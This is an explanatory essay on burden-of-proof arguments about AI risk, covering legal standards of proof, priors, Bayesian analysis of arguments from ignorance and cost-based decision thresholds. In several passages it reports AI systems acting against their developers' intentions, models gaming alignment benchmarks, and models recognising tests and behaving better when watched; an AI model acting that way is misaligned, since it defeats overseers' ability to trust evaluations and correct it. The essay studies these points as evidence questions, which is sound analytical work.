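# Bayesian and decision-theoretic critiques of burden-of-proof reasoning about AI risk

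## What a burden of proof is, and how both sides claim it in arguments about AI

In a dispute, the burden of proof, or onus, is the duty of one side to support its position or lose. The idea is most developed in law, but philosophers, scientists and campaigners also use it. It comes up often in arguments about AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some people hold that the companies building AI must show that it is safe, while others hold that the people issuing warnings must show that it is dangerous. Critics of both positions think an onus claim is shorthand for two quantities, how probable the harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that people would do better to argue about those directly.

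### Burdens, standards and ignorance

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion, which means it loses if the jury is still in doubt at the end. The standard of proof is how strong the case must be to meet that burden. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. A separate burden of production, the duty to present evidence on a point before the court will consider it, can fall on the defendant. For example, a murder defendant who pleads self-defence usually has to point to some evidence of it, though thin evidence is sometimes enough. The prosecution must then persuade the jury that the killing was not in self-defence.

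A legislature could send far more defendants to prison by lowering the standard of proof, even if the burden of persuasion stayed on the prosecution. An argument about who has the burden of proof is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how much proof would be enough, which people arguing about AI often leave out.

An acquittal means that the prosecution did not prove its case, not that the jury found the defendant innocent. Outside a courtroom this difference is easy to miss, and a claim about who bears the burden of proof can turn into an argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Two examples are "you have not proved that advanced AI is dangerous, so it is safe" and "you have not proved that it is safe, so it is dangerous." Both speakers treat a rule about who loses if the question stays open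 as an answer to the question. A regulator might sensibly refuse a licence because a developer had not shown that its system was safe, but nobody could infer from the refusal how likely a disaster was.

Some arguments from ignorance are reasonable. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, compare Senator McCarthy, who accused people of Communist connections because nothing in the files disproved them, with a biologist who assumes that a newly discovered species uses DNA because nothing suggests otherwise. Both arguments have the same form, but only McCarthy's is outrageous. They conclude that no formal test separates the good cases from the bad, and that the difference depends on background knowledge. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have built a Bayesian account of the argument from ignorance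 along these lines.

### Who says the burden is whose

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, as with any other product. They must show that their AI will be safe whatever its capability, whatever it learns, wherever people use it and for however long. Yampolskiy admits that this is a very high standard. He says nobody can practically show that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, and that a highly capable AI would be harder. He thinks the most anyone can hope to show is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". Almost any system would meet that weaker standard, while probably no developer could meet the original one. Yampolskiy leaves open how much proof would be enough.

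Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave a more careful version in November 2025. The institute had just called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Tegmark defended the call in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark said that it is "the company's obligation to demonstrate that they meet the standards", as drug companies do with clinical trials. As another example, he said that before anyone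 may start building a nuclear reactor, they have to calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is below one in 10,000 years.

Ball answered that "you can't prove a negative". Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that a turbine conforms to a given technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. The slogan is a weak reply to Tegmark, because the reactor rule requires a bound on the risk of a meltdown, not proof that one is impossible. Ball's worry about which statements to require for AI is harder to dismiss. AI systems are extremely general, and he doubted that anyone could say which statements would together establish safety without giving a regulator enormous power. He also placed part of the burden on the other side, saying there is still no persuasive evidence of how extinction would mechanically happen.

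Both men might have trouble getting the evidence they ask for. In September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. If Cotra is right, whichever side has the burden will lose under any demanding standard, which partly explains why people fight so hard over who has it.

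A different version of the claim concerns compensation after harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed strict liability for the most capable AI systems, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does whether or not the developer was careless. The institute says that making victims prove negligence would be an "impossible burden" because a few companies keep their design, training and safety choices to themselves. This argument rests on who holds the evidence, so it would apply even if everyone agreed on how likely the harm was.

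On the sceptical side, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, replied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they accuse the book of resting "an extreme thesis" on extraordinarily weak evidence. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AI systems, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, they argue, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence. They think hidden malice in today's AI is implausible for the same reason.

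The cookie example works mostly because people know a great deal about coworkers, and very few coworkers are poisoners. The lack of evidence of poisoning adds little. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI, so similar confidence in its safety would need a separate argument. Commenters on the essay also objected that some dangerous behaviours may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case their absence now offers little reassurance.

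A blunter sceptical argument uses Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The blogger daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, applies it to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. An online reply, *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, denies that it is extraordinary to say AI could be harmful, and suggests that optimists picture a few particular scenarios, find each one improbable and stop there. The two posts partly address different claims. "Will probably kill everyone" is much stronger than "could be harmful", and a person could easily find only the first extraordinary.

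### Stating a prior instead

"Extraordinary" here seems to mean "improbable before we look at the evidence", or having a low prior. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Ball gave a good example in the same debate. In the spring of 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill about AI models that might help cause cyber or biological disasters, because he was not sure the next models would be that dangerous. He said that a model that could reason deliberately and reflectively would change his mind. OpenAI then released o1, which reasoned in that way and did much better at biology and hacking. Ball raised his estimate, and the next year he supported a narrower bill, SB 53.

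He still thought the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic might be low, but it was enough that the chance had risen by a large fraction and that a pandemic would be terrible. He was reasoning about expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $100.

Some participants in the AI debate would therefore drop the phrase "burden of proof" and have people say "my prior is such-and-such, and here's why". They object that people who assign the burden of proof hide their choice of comparison and leave all the work to their opponents. For example, someone who says that supporters of vaccination must prove that it helps, because putting something in your body is unusual, assumes without saying so that vaccines belong with other things people put in their bodies. If people state their priors and explain them,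 the other side can see the comparison and challenge it.

For a pause in AI development they offer several possible starting points:

- AI is just another new technology, and the question is whether pausing new technologies is generally a good idea.
- AI is an extinction risk like the one hurtling towards Earth in the film *Don't Look Up*, and a pause is right unless evidence turns up against it.
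- Polls of experts settle the starting point, and anyone who wants to depart from them needs evidence.

This is an improvement, I'd-rather-you-than-me rhetoric being what it usually replaces, but it does not get rid of defaults.

The *Don't Look Up* entry tells people to pause unless someone shows they shouldn't, which puts the burden of proof on those who oppose a pause. A prior about danger is not enough to decide whether to pause, because the decision also depends on the downsides of pausing.

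The proposal has drawn two objections. The first is that anybody can announce a prior. If you say you saw a unicorn and I say my prior for unicorns is very low, you can reply that yours is high, and then our beliefs look equally respectable. Saying that the burden is on you at least conveys that your prior ought to be low too. The second objection is that talk of a burden of proof is harmless if it means only that people who make a claim owe reasons to those they want to convince. That rule favours neither side, since Tegmark and Ball were both trying to convince people. But it is closer to a burden of production than to a burden of persuasion, because it doesn't settle what happens if neither of them convinces anyone.

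Stating priors at least shows where a disagreement lies. A sceptic responding to *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that out of all possible decades, any single one has far less than a 1% chance of being the one in which superintelligence arrives, and that there is little evidence to overcome this. Richard Chappell replied in the same thread in January 2026 that decades are not all alike, and that superintelligence is disproportionately likely in those that already have certain features. That left them with a question they could work on, whether this decade resembles an average one, rather than a potentially endless dispute over who has the burden of proof.

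### Evidential and prudential burdens

Pigliucci and Boudry would keep the burden of proof, but they want people to say which kind they mean. An evidential burden comes from a low prior, so the side whose claim is less plausible at the outset has more to show. A prudential burden arises when one kind of error does more harm than the other. When a danger is suspected, a false positive means acting against a danger that is not real, and a false negative means failing to act against one that is. With smoke alarms and cancer screening, the false negative is worse, so it makes sense to act on weak evidence. In a criminal court, a false positive means convicting an innocent person, and the presumption of innocence reflects a judgement that this is worse than letting a guilty person go.

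Neither kind of burden falls automatically on whoever makes the "positive" claim, although many sceptics of the paranormal say it does. To affirm a claim is to deny its negation, so anyone can turn a positive claim into a negative one by rewording it. "Superintelligent AI will escape human control" sounds positive, but so does "superintelligent AI will remain under human control". The rule can also put the burden on the wrong side. Historians who say that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the concentration camps are making a positive claim, but the burden is on the people who deny it, because the evidence is already overwhelming. Pigliucci and Boudry accept that where experts have no view, the burden arguably rests on whoever says something new or interesting, and they suspect that the mistaken rule grew out of this.

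They also answer the unicorn problem by arguing that priors cannot be a matter of personal taste, or a ufologist could escape the burden just by being credulous. In their view, everyone should start from common background knowledge, which in practice means what the relevant experts agree on. This works for flying saucers but helps much less with AI. Ball, when pressed, put the probability of doom at 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously, while the host of The Cognitive Revolution could not see any argument that would get him below 1%. People also disagree about which experts to ask. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the wrong ones, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe.

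People can disagree about costs, but Pigliucci and Boudry observe that they usually agree that the feared event would be bad and argue mainly about its probability. Some evidence suggests that this holds for AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. Across all the AI topics in the study, pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.85 against 5.47), and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length.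 If so, they took on a burden of proof that no one had assigned to them, though the gap is small and other explanations are possible.

People who agree that extinction is unacceptable agree only about how bad a false negative would be, which here means failing to ban AI that causes extinction. Ball's case against a ban relies heavily on the harm of a false positive, a needless ban that would prevent advances in medicine and science, and people can differ a lot about how much those advances are worth.

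A prudential burden always needs a prior too. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of the fear that mobile phones cause cancer. However bad cancer is, one still has to ask how plausible it is that low-energy radiation causes it, and a precautionary policy that ignores this question can paralyse everything. The reverse does not hold, because only the prior matters when mistakes in either direction would be equally bad, though a difference in how bad they would be can decide what to do when the priors are equal.

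This suggests that an evidential burden reduces to a low prior, together with how much the evidence, or the lack of it, should move that prior. A prudential burden would reduce to expected loss, and the philosopher Huw Price has argued in this way from the consequences of error. If both reductions are right, "the burden of proof is on you" adds nothing to a full statement of the probabilities and the stakes. Defenders of assigned burdens think it does add something, because a rule about who must produce evidence, and who loses without it, can change what people investigate.

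## The argument from ignorance as a question of probability

An evidential burden comes from a low prior, but a prior is only where people start. They also need to know how far a piece of evidence, or the lack of any, should move them. Oaksford and Hahn worked on this question using two arguments that look much alike:

- Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't.
- This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects.

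Logic textbooks commonly treat arguments like these as fallacies. The ghost argument is terrible, but the drug argument can be very good if researchers have run large, careful trials. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. On their account, an argument's strength depends on how probable the claim was initially and how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

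The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them is weak. Most people give ghosts a very low prior, and nobody has a test that could reliably detect one. Since no search could show that a house was free of ghosts, people would have failed to disprove them whether or not they existed. A harmful drug, by contrast, would probably have made some patients in a large trial ill, so finding no such harm is evidence that the drug is safe.

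### How much a clean test should reassure

Suppose a laboratory tests an AI system for a dangerous tendency, such as a willingness to sabotage its developers' work, and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on three probabilities. The prior, *h*, is the probability assigned before testing that the system is dangerous. The sensitivity, *n*, is the probability that the test detects danger if the system is dangerous. The selectivity, *l*, which statisticians usually call specificity, is the probability that the test finds nothing if the system is not dangerous.

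Imagine 1,000 such systems, with *h* = 0.2, *n* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.95. Of the 200 dangerous systems, the test catches 180 and misses 20. Of the 800 harmless ones, it passes 760 and wrongly flags 40. So 780 systems get a clean result and 20 of those are dangerous, which leaves a risk of 20/780, or about 2.6%.

The general formula follows the same steps. A system is safe and gets a clean result with probability *l*(1 − *h*), and it is dangerous and gets a clean result with probability (1 − *n*)*h*. The total probability of a clean result is the sum of these, so Bayes' theorem gives:

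P(safe | clean test) = *l*(1 − *h*) / (*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*)

Here is what happens to the 20% prior at three levels of sensitivity, keeping the selectivity at 0.95:

| Sensitivity | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 81.8% |
| 0.3 | 15.6% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 20% |

A test that flags 5% of dangerous systems (a sensitivity of 0.05) and 5% of harmless ones gives no information about whether a system is dangerous. The risk therefore stays at 20% whether or not the test raises an alarm.

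With a sensitivity of 0.3, an alarm triples the risk while a clean result barely dents it. This is typical of tests that miss a lot but rarely raise false alarms. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give an exact condition for when an alarm supports "dangerous" more strongly than a clean result supports "safe":

*h*²*n*(1 − *n*) > (1 − *h*)²*l*(1 − *l*)

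If the prior is 50%, the condition holds whenever the selectivity is higher than the sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. They say many clinical and psychological tests meet both requirements.

The condition can fail when the prior is low, and it does here. Before the test, people were 80% confident that the system was safe. A clean result from the test with a sensitivity of 0.3 should raise that to 84.4%, while an alarm should raise their confidence that it is dangerous from 20% to 60%. The clean result leaves people more confident in its conclusion, even though the alarm changes their beliefs much more. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, therefore distinguish how convinced an argument leaves people from how much it changed their minds. A company could truthfully announce that it had tested its system and was 84% confident of its safety, although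 the test had contributed almost nothing to that confidence.

The distinction also helps people who start from different priors, because they can agree on how strong the test's evidence is while still disagreeing about the danger. A clean result from the test with a sensitivity of 0.9 divides the odds of danger by 9.5, whatever the prior. Someone who started at 50% should end up at about 9.5%, and someone who started at 1% should end up at about 0.1%.

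Running more tests helps if the tests' errors are independent. Ten clean results from independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.3, would reduce the 20% risk to about 1.2%. But if a dangerous system passes one test because it has a general way of passing tests, it will probably pass the other nine too, and ten clean results are little more evidence of safety than one.

### Whether anyone looked, and whether the record is complete

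*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, contrary to a saying Carl Sagan liked to repeat. If bears usually leave tracks in the snow, and you look around your cabin and find none, you should think it less likely that a bear has visited, whatever your prior was, unless you were already certain. How much less likely depends on how reliably bears leave tracks.

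Stephens adds that somebody must have looked. If you stay indoors, you will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so not seeing any isn't evidence either way. Looking isn't always enough either. If you share the cabin with a friend who covers up any bear tracks he finds, there will be no tracks in the morning whether or not a bear came, so even a careful search won't help you find out.

In other cases people consult a record and need to know how complete it is. The philosopher Douglas Walton gives the example of a train timetable. If Hatfield isn't among the stops listed for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, you can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. Philosophers call this completeness epistemic closure, and Hahn and colleagues point out that it comes in degrees.

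In their example, you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This is no help if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has answered, Smith is coming. In between, the more people have replied, the more likely it is that he's coming. If you initially thought Smith was as likely to come as not, and people who aren't coming reply at the same rate as everyone else, the probability that he's coming rises to 67% if half the staff have replied and 91% if 90% have. The organiser's answer is weaker evidence if people who aren't coming tend not to reply.

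Like the argument about ghosts, the picnic argument infers that something is true from the fact that nobody has said it isn't, but it can still be a good argument. The same reasoning applies to a company's published list of AI incidents. A short list is much more reassuring if the company has to report every incident than if it can leave out the embarrassing ones.

### What people find convincing

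Oaksford and Hahn also tested whether people judge arguments in roughly this way. In their 2004 experiment, participants read short dialogues on two topics. According to Hahn and colleagues' summary, participants found positive arguments ("it is toxic, because a toxic effect appeared") more convincing than negative ones, and 50 studies more convincing than one. They also took account of how strongly the listener in the dialogue already believed the conclusion.

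The difference between one study and fifty is obvious, so in 2005 Hahn and colleagues tested subtler differences. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University dialogues on four topics, including the privatisation of public transport and the dangers of cloning. In one dialogue, Brenda tries to make Adam more certain that privatisation is beneficial, citing either a non-governmental research body or a television interview with passers-by. Adam is either "fairly convinced" at first or only sort of believes it. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Adam should be after hearing Brenda's argument.

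| What varied | Mean ratings |
|---|---|
| Source: more reliable or less reliable | 5.58 and 3.21 |
| Evidence: positive or negative | 4.53 and 4.27 |
| Prior belief: stronger or weaker | 4.47 and 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but only the first, the effect of who was speaking, was large. The effect of prior belief was only 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, though the two descriptions of Adam's belief were not very different either.

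A second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, tested arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts. The topics were a book in a library, a train's stops, a hospital procedure and a secret treaty, and each participant saw only one form of argument for each topic. Arguments from silence were always less convincing than a direct positive statement. In the library case, however, the supposedly fallacious form was more convincing than the respectable one. Participants gave 6.16 to the argument that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't show that it's missing, and 4.0 to the argument that it isn't on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't show that it is.

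This is good evidence that people don't judge these arguments by form alone. It is weaker evidence that epistemic closure explains the differences, because the experimenters varied closure by changing the topic, and libraries and secret treaties differ in many other ways. The experimenters also report that ratings for the ghost form averaged 3.36, significantly above zero, but this shows little because the scale has no negative numbers.

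Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the account to circular arguments and slippery slopes, and fitted a Bayesian model to the ratings from the 2005 dialogues. Fitting a model to ratings already collected is a fairly weak test. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes a stronger one by Harris, Hsu and Madsen, who studied the argument that a policy is bad because Hitler adopted it. They asked participants what proportions of good and bad policies they thought Hitler had been responsible for, and used the answers to predict how convincing the same participants would find the argument on different topics. The predictions, which involved no free parameters, accounted for 92% of the variation between topics.

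None of this establishes that people *ought* to reason this way. Ratings measure what people find convincing, and people find many bad arguments convincing. Corner and Hahn (2012) accept this in *Normative theories of argumentation* and add that people's failures to follow the rule wouldn't refute it. Multiplying 3,784 by 457 has a right answer even though most people can't do it in their heads.

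Their main justification is instead the Dutch book argument, named after a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to "this system is dangerous" and also 60% to "this system is safe". They should then be willing to pay 60p each for two tickets, one worth £1 if the system is dangerous and the other worth £1 if it is safe. They would spend £1.20 and be certain to get back only £1. Only people whose probabilities obey the usual rules are immune to this. The argument shows that the probabilities are inconsistent, so it applies even to people who never gamble.

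Corner and Hahn acknowledge that the version of the argument that covers changing one's mind over time is less well established than the version for bets placed all at once. The argument also doesn't determine what probability to start with, so a person who puts AI catastrophe at 0.01% and a person who puts it at 90% can both be consistent. Hahn and Oaksford note that enough good data will eventually bring people's probabilities together unless someone starts at exactly 0 or 1, but nobody has such data on AI catastrophe.

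### Breaking the rules of discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded an approach called pragma-dialectics, offer a rival explanation of what is wrong with the argument about ghosts. They regard fallacies as breaches of the rules for reasonable discussion. One of their rules is that a person who has questioned a claim may always challenge the other person to defend it. Someone who answers "well, you can't prove ghosts *don't* exist" has given no defence and has tried to shift the burden of proof onto the questioner. Several textbook authors and philosophers explain the fallacy this way.

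Hahn and colleagues reply that this cannot explain why some arguments from silence are stronger than others within the same kind of discussion. Even when the roles and rules of a conversation about a drug stay the same, "fifty trials found nothing" is a better argument than "one trial found nothing". They also think the explanation is circular, because "shifting the burden of proof" is just a name for arguments that people have already judged to be weak. Citing silence shifts the burden only if silence is a bad reason in that case, and judging that requires looking at the prior and the quality of the search.

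This seems right about the strength of arguments, but people can also misbehave in how they argue. A company that refuses to explain why it thinks its system is safe has done something wrong even if the system is safe, and so has a campaigner who shouts down the company's reply. *Rational argument, rational inference* treats rules of procedure and standards for evidence as complementary for much the same reason. The Bayesian account can replace the rules of procedure as an explanation of why the ghost argument is weak, but not as a guide to how people should conduct an argument.

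Hahn and Oaksford blame part of the confusion on the idea that people must either accept or reject a claim, which they think has led philosophers to overuse the burden of proof. The burden of proof makes sense in law because a court has to convict or acquit, so it needs a threshold and a rule for cases that fall short of it. Many discussions don't require a decision. If you persuade me that the risk from AI is 10% when I had thought it was 3%, the discussion has achieved something, whether or not either figure counts as "proved". Hahn and Oaksford therefore object to carrying the burden of proof over from law into ordinary argument, though *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends the transfer.

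Arguments about AI often concern both how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it. People can discuss the likelihood without setting a threshold, but a regulator deciding whether to license a system needs one, and where to set it depends on how bad the possible errors would be.

### "No AI has yet caused a catastrophe"

People sometimes argue that AI is safe because it has not yet caused a catastrophe. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been by now if AI were dangerous.

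One can treat history as a test for whether AI poses a danger of catastrophe. The test's specificity is 1, because AI that poses no such danger won't cause a catastrophe. Its sensitivity is the probability that a real danger would already have produced one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a 50% chance that, if it is, existing systems would already have caused a catastrophe. Since none has occurred, they should lower their 20% estimate to about 11%. If they instead think a catastrophe would almost certainly require far more capable systems, and put the chance so far at 1%, they should lower it only to 19.8%.

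The lack of a catastrophe so far counts against anyone who expected disaster from systems like today's, but hardly against Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn about superintelligence. It will be stronger evidence as AI approaches the level at which people have said the danger begins, provided they don't keep raising that level.

Stephens's account requires people to use everything they know, including the 2026 incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions. How much those incidents should raise the probability of a catastrophe is debatable, but it would be odd to leave them out while counting the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet.

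Safety tests should be more informative than history, because developers can look for dangerous behaviour before it does any harm. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly found that advanced models can often recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. A dangerous model that behaved well only during tests would pass them, so these findings are a reason to assume that tests are less sensitive than their designers hoped. In the worked example, lowering the sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the risk that remains after a clean result from 2.6% to 15.6%.

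If dangerous models were more likely than harmless ones to get a clean result, a clean result would be evidence of danger. With a sensitivity of 0.01 and the same specificity of 0.95, it would raise the risk slightly, from 20% to 20.7%. There is no particular reason to think that today's tests are this bad, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat on it. But nobody can say how strong the evidence from a clean result is without some estimate of how often a dangerous model would get one. One way to estimate this is to deliberately build models with known dangerous tendencies and see how many the test catches, though these may be easier to catch than models that became dangerous unintentionally.

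### "Nobody has proved that AI is safe"

The opposite argument, that AI must be dangerous because nobody has proved it safe, has the same problem. There will be no sound proof of safety if AI is dangerous, but there will probably be none even if AI is safe, because nobody yet knows how to produce one. Suppose researchers had only a 1% chance of finding a proof by now if AI were safe. The lack of a proof should then raise the estimated probability that AI is dangerous from 20% to just 20.2%.

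A failed attempt to prove a system safe would be real evidence of danger if there were an established method that worked for most safe systems, much as a failed clinical trial is evidence against a drug. If 80% of safe systems could pass some demanding assessment and no dangerous system could, failing it would raise a system's risk of being dangerous from 20% to about 56%. "Nobody has proved it safe" can describe both this case and the one where no method exists, so it helps to know whether anyone has tried and what method they used.

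If no method exists for proving a system safe, the lack of a proof adds almost nothing to a regulator's case for refusing a licence, so that case has to rest on the original 20% risk and the harm a mistake would cause.

### Is lack of proof ever an argument against an idea?

Some people who take AI risk seriously object when critics treat the lack of conclusive evidence as a reason to doubt it. They say a lack of proof reflects the arguments made so far, not whether the idea is true. Before the telescope was invented, someone could have claimed that other planets have moons and given a hopelessly muddled argument for it. That bad argument would have been no reason to think the planets have no moons. If you didn't believe the claim after hearing it, the accurate explanation would be that your prior was low and the argument didn't change it.

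This is correct as a default, and the formula shows why. Before telescopes, people would have had no good evidence of the moons whether or not they existed, so the lack of evidence should not have changed anyone's estimate. The formula also shows a common mistake, in which someone starts with a low prior, hears a bad argument for a claim, and becomes even more confident that the claim is false.

The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence does not hold in every case, as its defenders admit. Some claims imply that good evidence should be easy to find. If somebody says that every current AI model is obviously malicious, and a few hours with the models reveal no malice, that result counts against the claim. Defenders call this a null result rather than a real absence of evidence, which is Stephens's distinction between searching without success and not searching.

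The lack of a good *argument* is a harder case. One critic reasoned that if leading experts write a book defending a position and it contains nothing convincing, this counts against the position. That inference can be sound. Experts who want to persuade people usually include their best arguments, so if good arguments existed, they would probably be in the book.

The probability that a reader would find a convincing argument, if one exists, depends on the book and on the reader. A defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* pointed out that the book is short and written for the general public, so it may leave out arguments that an expert would find stronger. Readers may also fail to recognise a good argument about an unfamiliar subject. Someone who had worked through the technical literature and found nothing convincing would have a better reason to lower their estimate of the risk than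 someone who had read one popular book.

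## Deriving the burden from the costs of error

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to act against a possible danger. A false positive, or needless action, would cost *F*, and a false negative would cost *M*. If the danger has probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore the better bet when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

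*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the units don't matter.

### The threshold in court

The law professor John Kaplan proposed a rule of this kind for trials in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". In a criminal court, *F* is the cost of convicting an innocent person and *M* the cost of acquitting a guilty one. If *F* is ten times *M*, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%, which is roughly in line with "beyond reasonable doubt". If *F* and *M* are equal, the threshold is 50%, the usual standard in civil cases.

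In *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), Ligertwood objected that criminal courts don't reason like this. Suppose a man with a bad record and no job is charged with one of a spate of burglaries in a town. The jury might think that freeing a serial burglar would do enormous harm, while wrongly convicting this man would do little and might still deter the real culprit. Under Kaplan's formula, the jury should then convict on slight evidence. The law forbids this and keeps the standard the same whatever the consequences. Ligertwood found Australian civil courts more flexible, since they require stronger proof of a grave allegation such as fraud, but even they ignore some real consequences, including whether the defendant has insurance.

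One can avoid the burglary result by restricting which costs count. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) counts only failures of retributive justice and the severity of undeserved punishment, which keeps the threshold above 50% for every crime. Günther gets a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, for murder by supposing that every three years in prison add one unit of severity, so that a 30-year sentence scores 10. This scale is only illustrative, and one unit for every six years would have given 83%. The standard of proof that the formula produces therefore depends on a judgement about costs that someone has to make first.

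Günther also notes a common criticism of Kaplan's formula, that it counts the harm from mistakes but leaves out the value of correct decisions. This matters quite a lot for AI, because banning a technology has drawbacks even when the danger is real.

### One probability, two answers

Suppose that failing to act against a real AI danger would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If it proved needless, a light measure such as a duty to report large training runs would cause a loss of 1 unit, and a long ban on training advanced systems would cause a loss of 100.

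| Decision | *F* | *M* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a defendant | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Find for the claimant in a civil case | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Require reports | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ban training | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |

At a probability of 1%, the reporting duty passes easily and the ban fails. The burden of proof about AI risk therefore depends on the policy, even for one person with one estimate of the risk. A supporter of the ban must find evidence that raises the odds of danger about tenfold, while an opponent of the reporting duty must find evidence that lowers them about tenfold. A clean result from the test with a sensitivity of 0.9 would lower them by slightly less than that.

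The simple formula assumes that the measure works and that it costs nothing when it is needed. If society bears the cost *F* whether or not the danger is real, the threshold becomes *F*/*M*, and the figures stay at about 0.1% and 10%. The measure's effectiveness matters far more. If the reporting duty would prevent only one in twenty catastrophes, its threshold rises from 0.1% to 2%, and it too fails at a probability of 1%.

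### A low bar for what?

Huw Price keeps the language of burdens but derives them from the stakes. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People therefore have to show a great deal to justify dismissing a possible catastrophe, but very little to justify looking into it.

Aviation regulators already demand stronger assurance against worse failures. They want a failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, conventionally about one in a billion for each hour of flight, but tolerate minor faults far more often. The space shuttle *Challenger* is the standard example of reversing the burden of proof. The night before it broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had to prove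 the launch unsafe, the reverse of normal practice. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures nearer 1 in 100.

Price thinks well-qualified people forget this principle when they talk about AI. One of his examples is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged everyone to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. If he is right about the bar, it isn't enough for critics to call a catastrophe speculative. They have to show that it is improbable enough to ignore, which is much harder. That is a fair criticism, but the editorial also complained that talk of doomsday distracts people from present harms. That complaint is a claim about *F*, and Price's principle doesn't answer it.

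The *Challenger* case is clear partly because waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm. It supports a low bar for investigating AI risk, funding research on it and taking precautions with small downsides, but not for restrictions that impose large losses, which have a larger *F* and so a higher threshold. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of limits on releasing AI models openly, where governments would be asking people who benefit from open models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk. The essay adds that such a policy needs more explanation when some people lose more from it than others. The formula doesn't account for this, because it adds up everybody's losses regardless of who bears them.

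### Putting numbers on both sides

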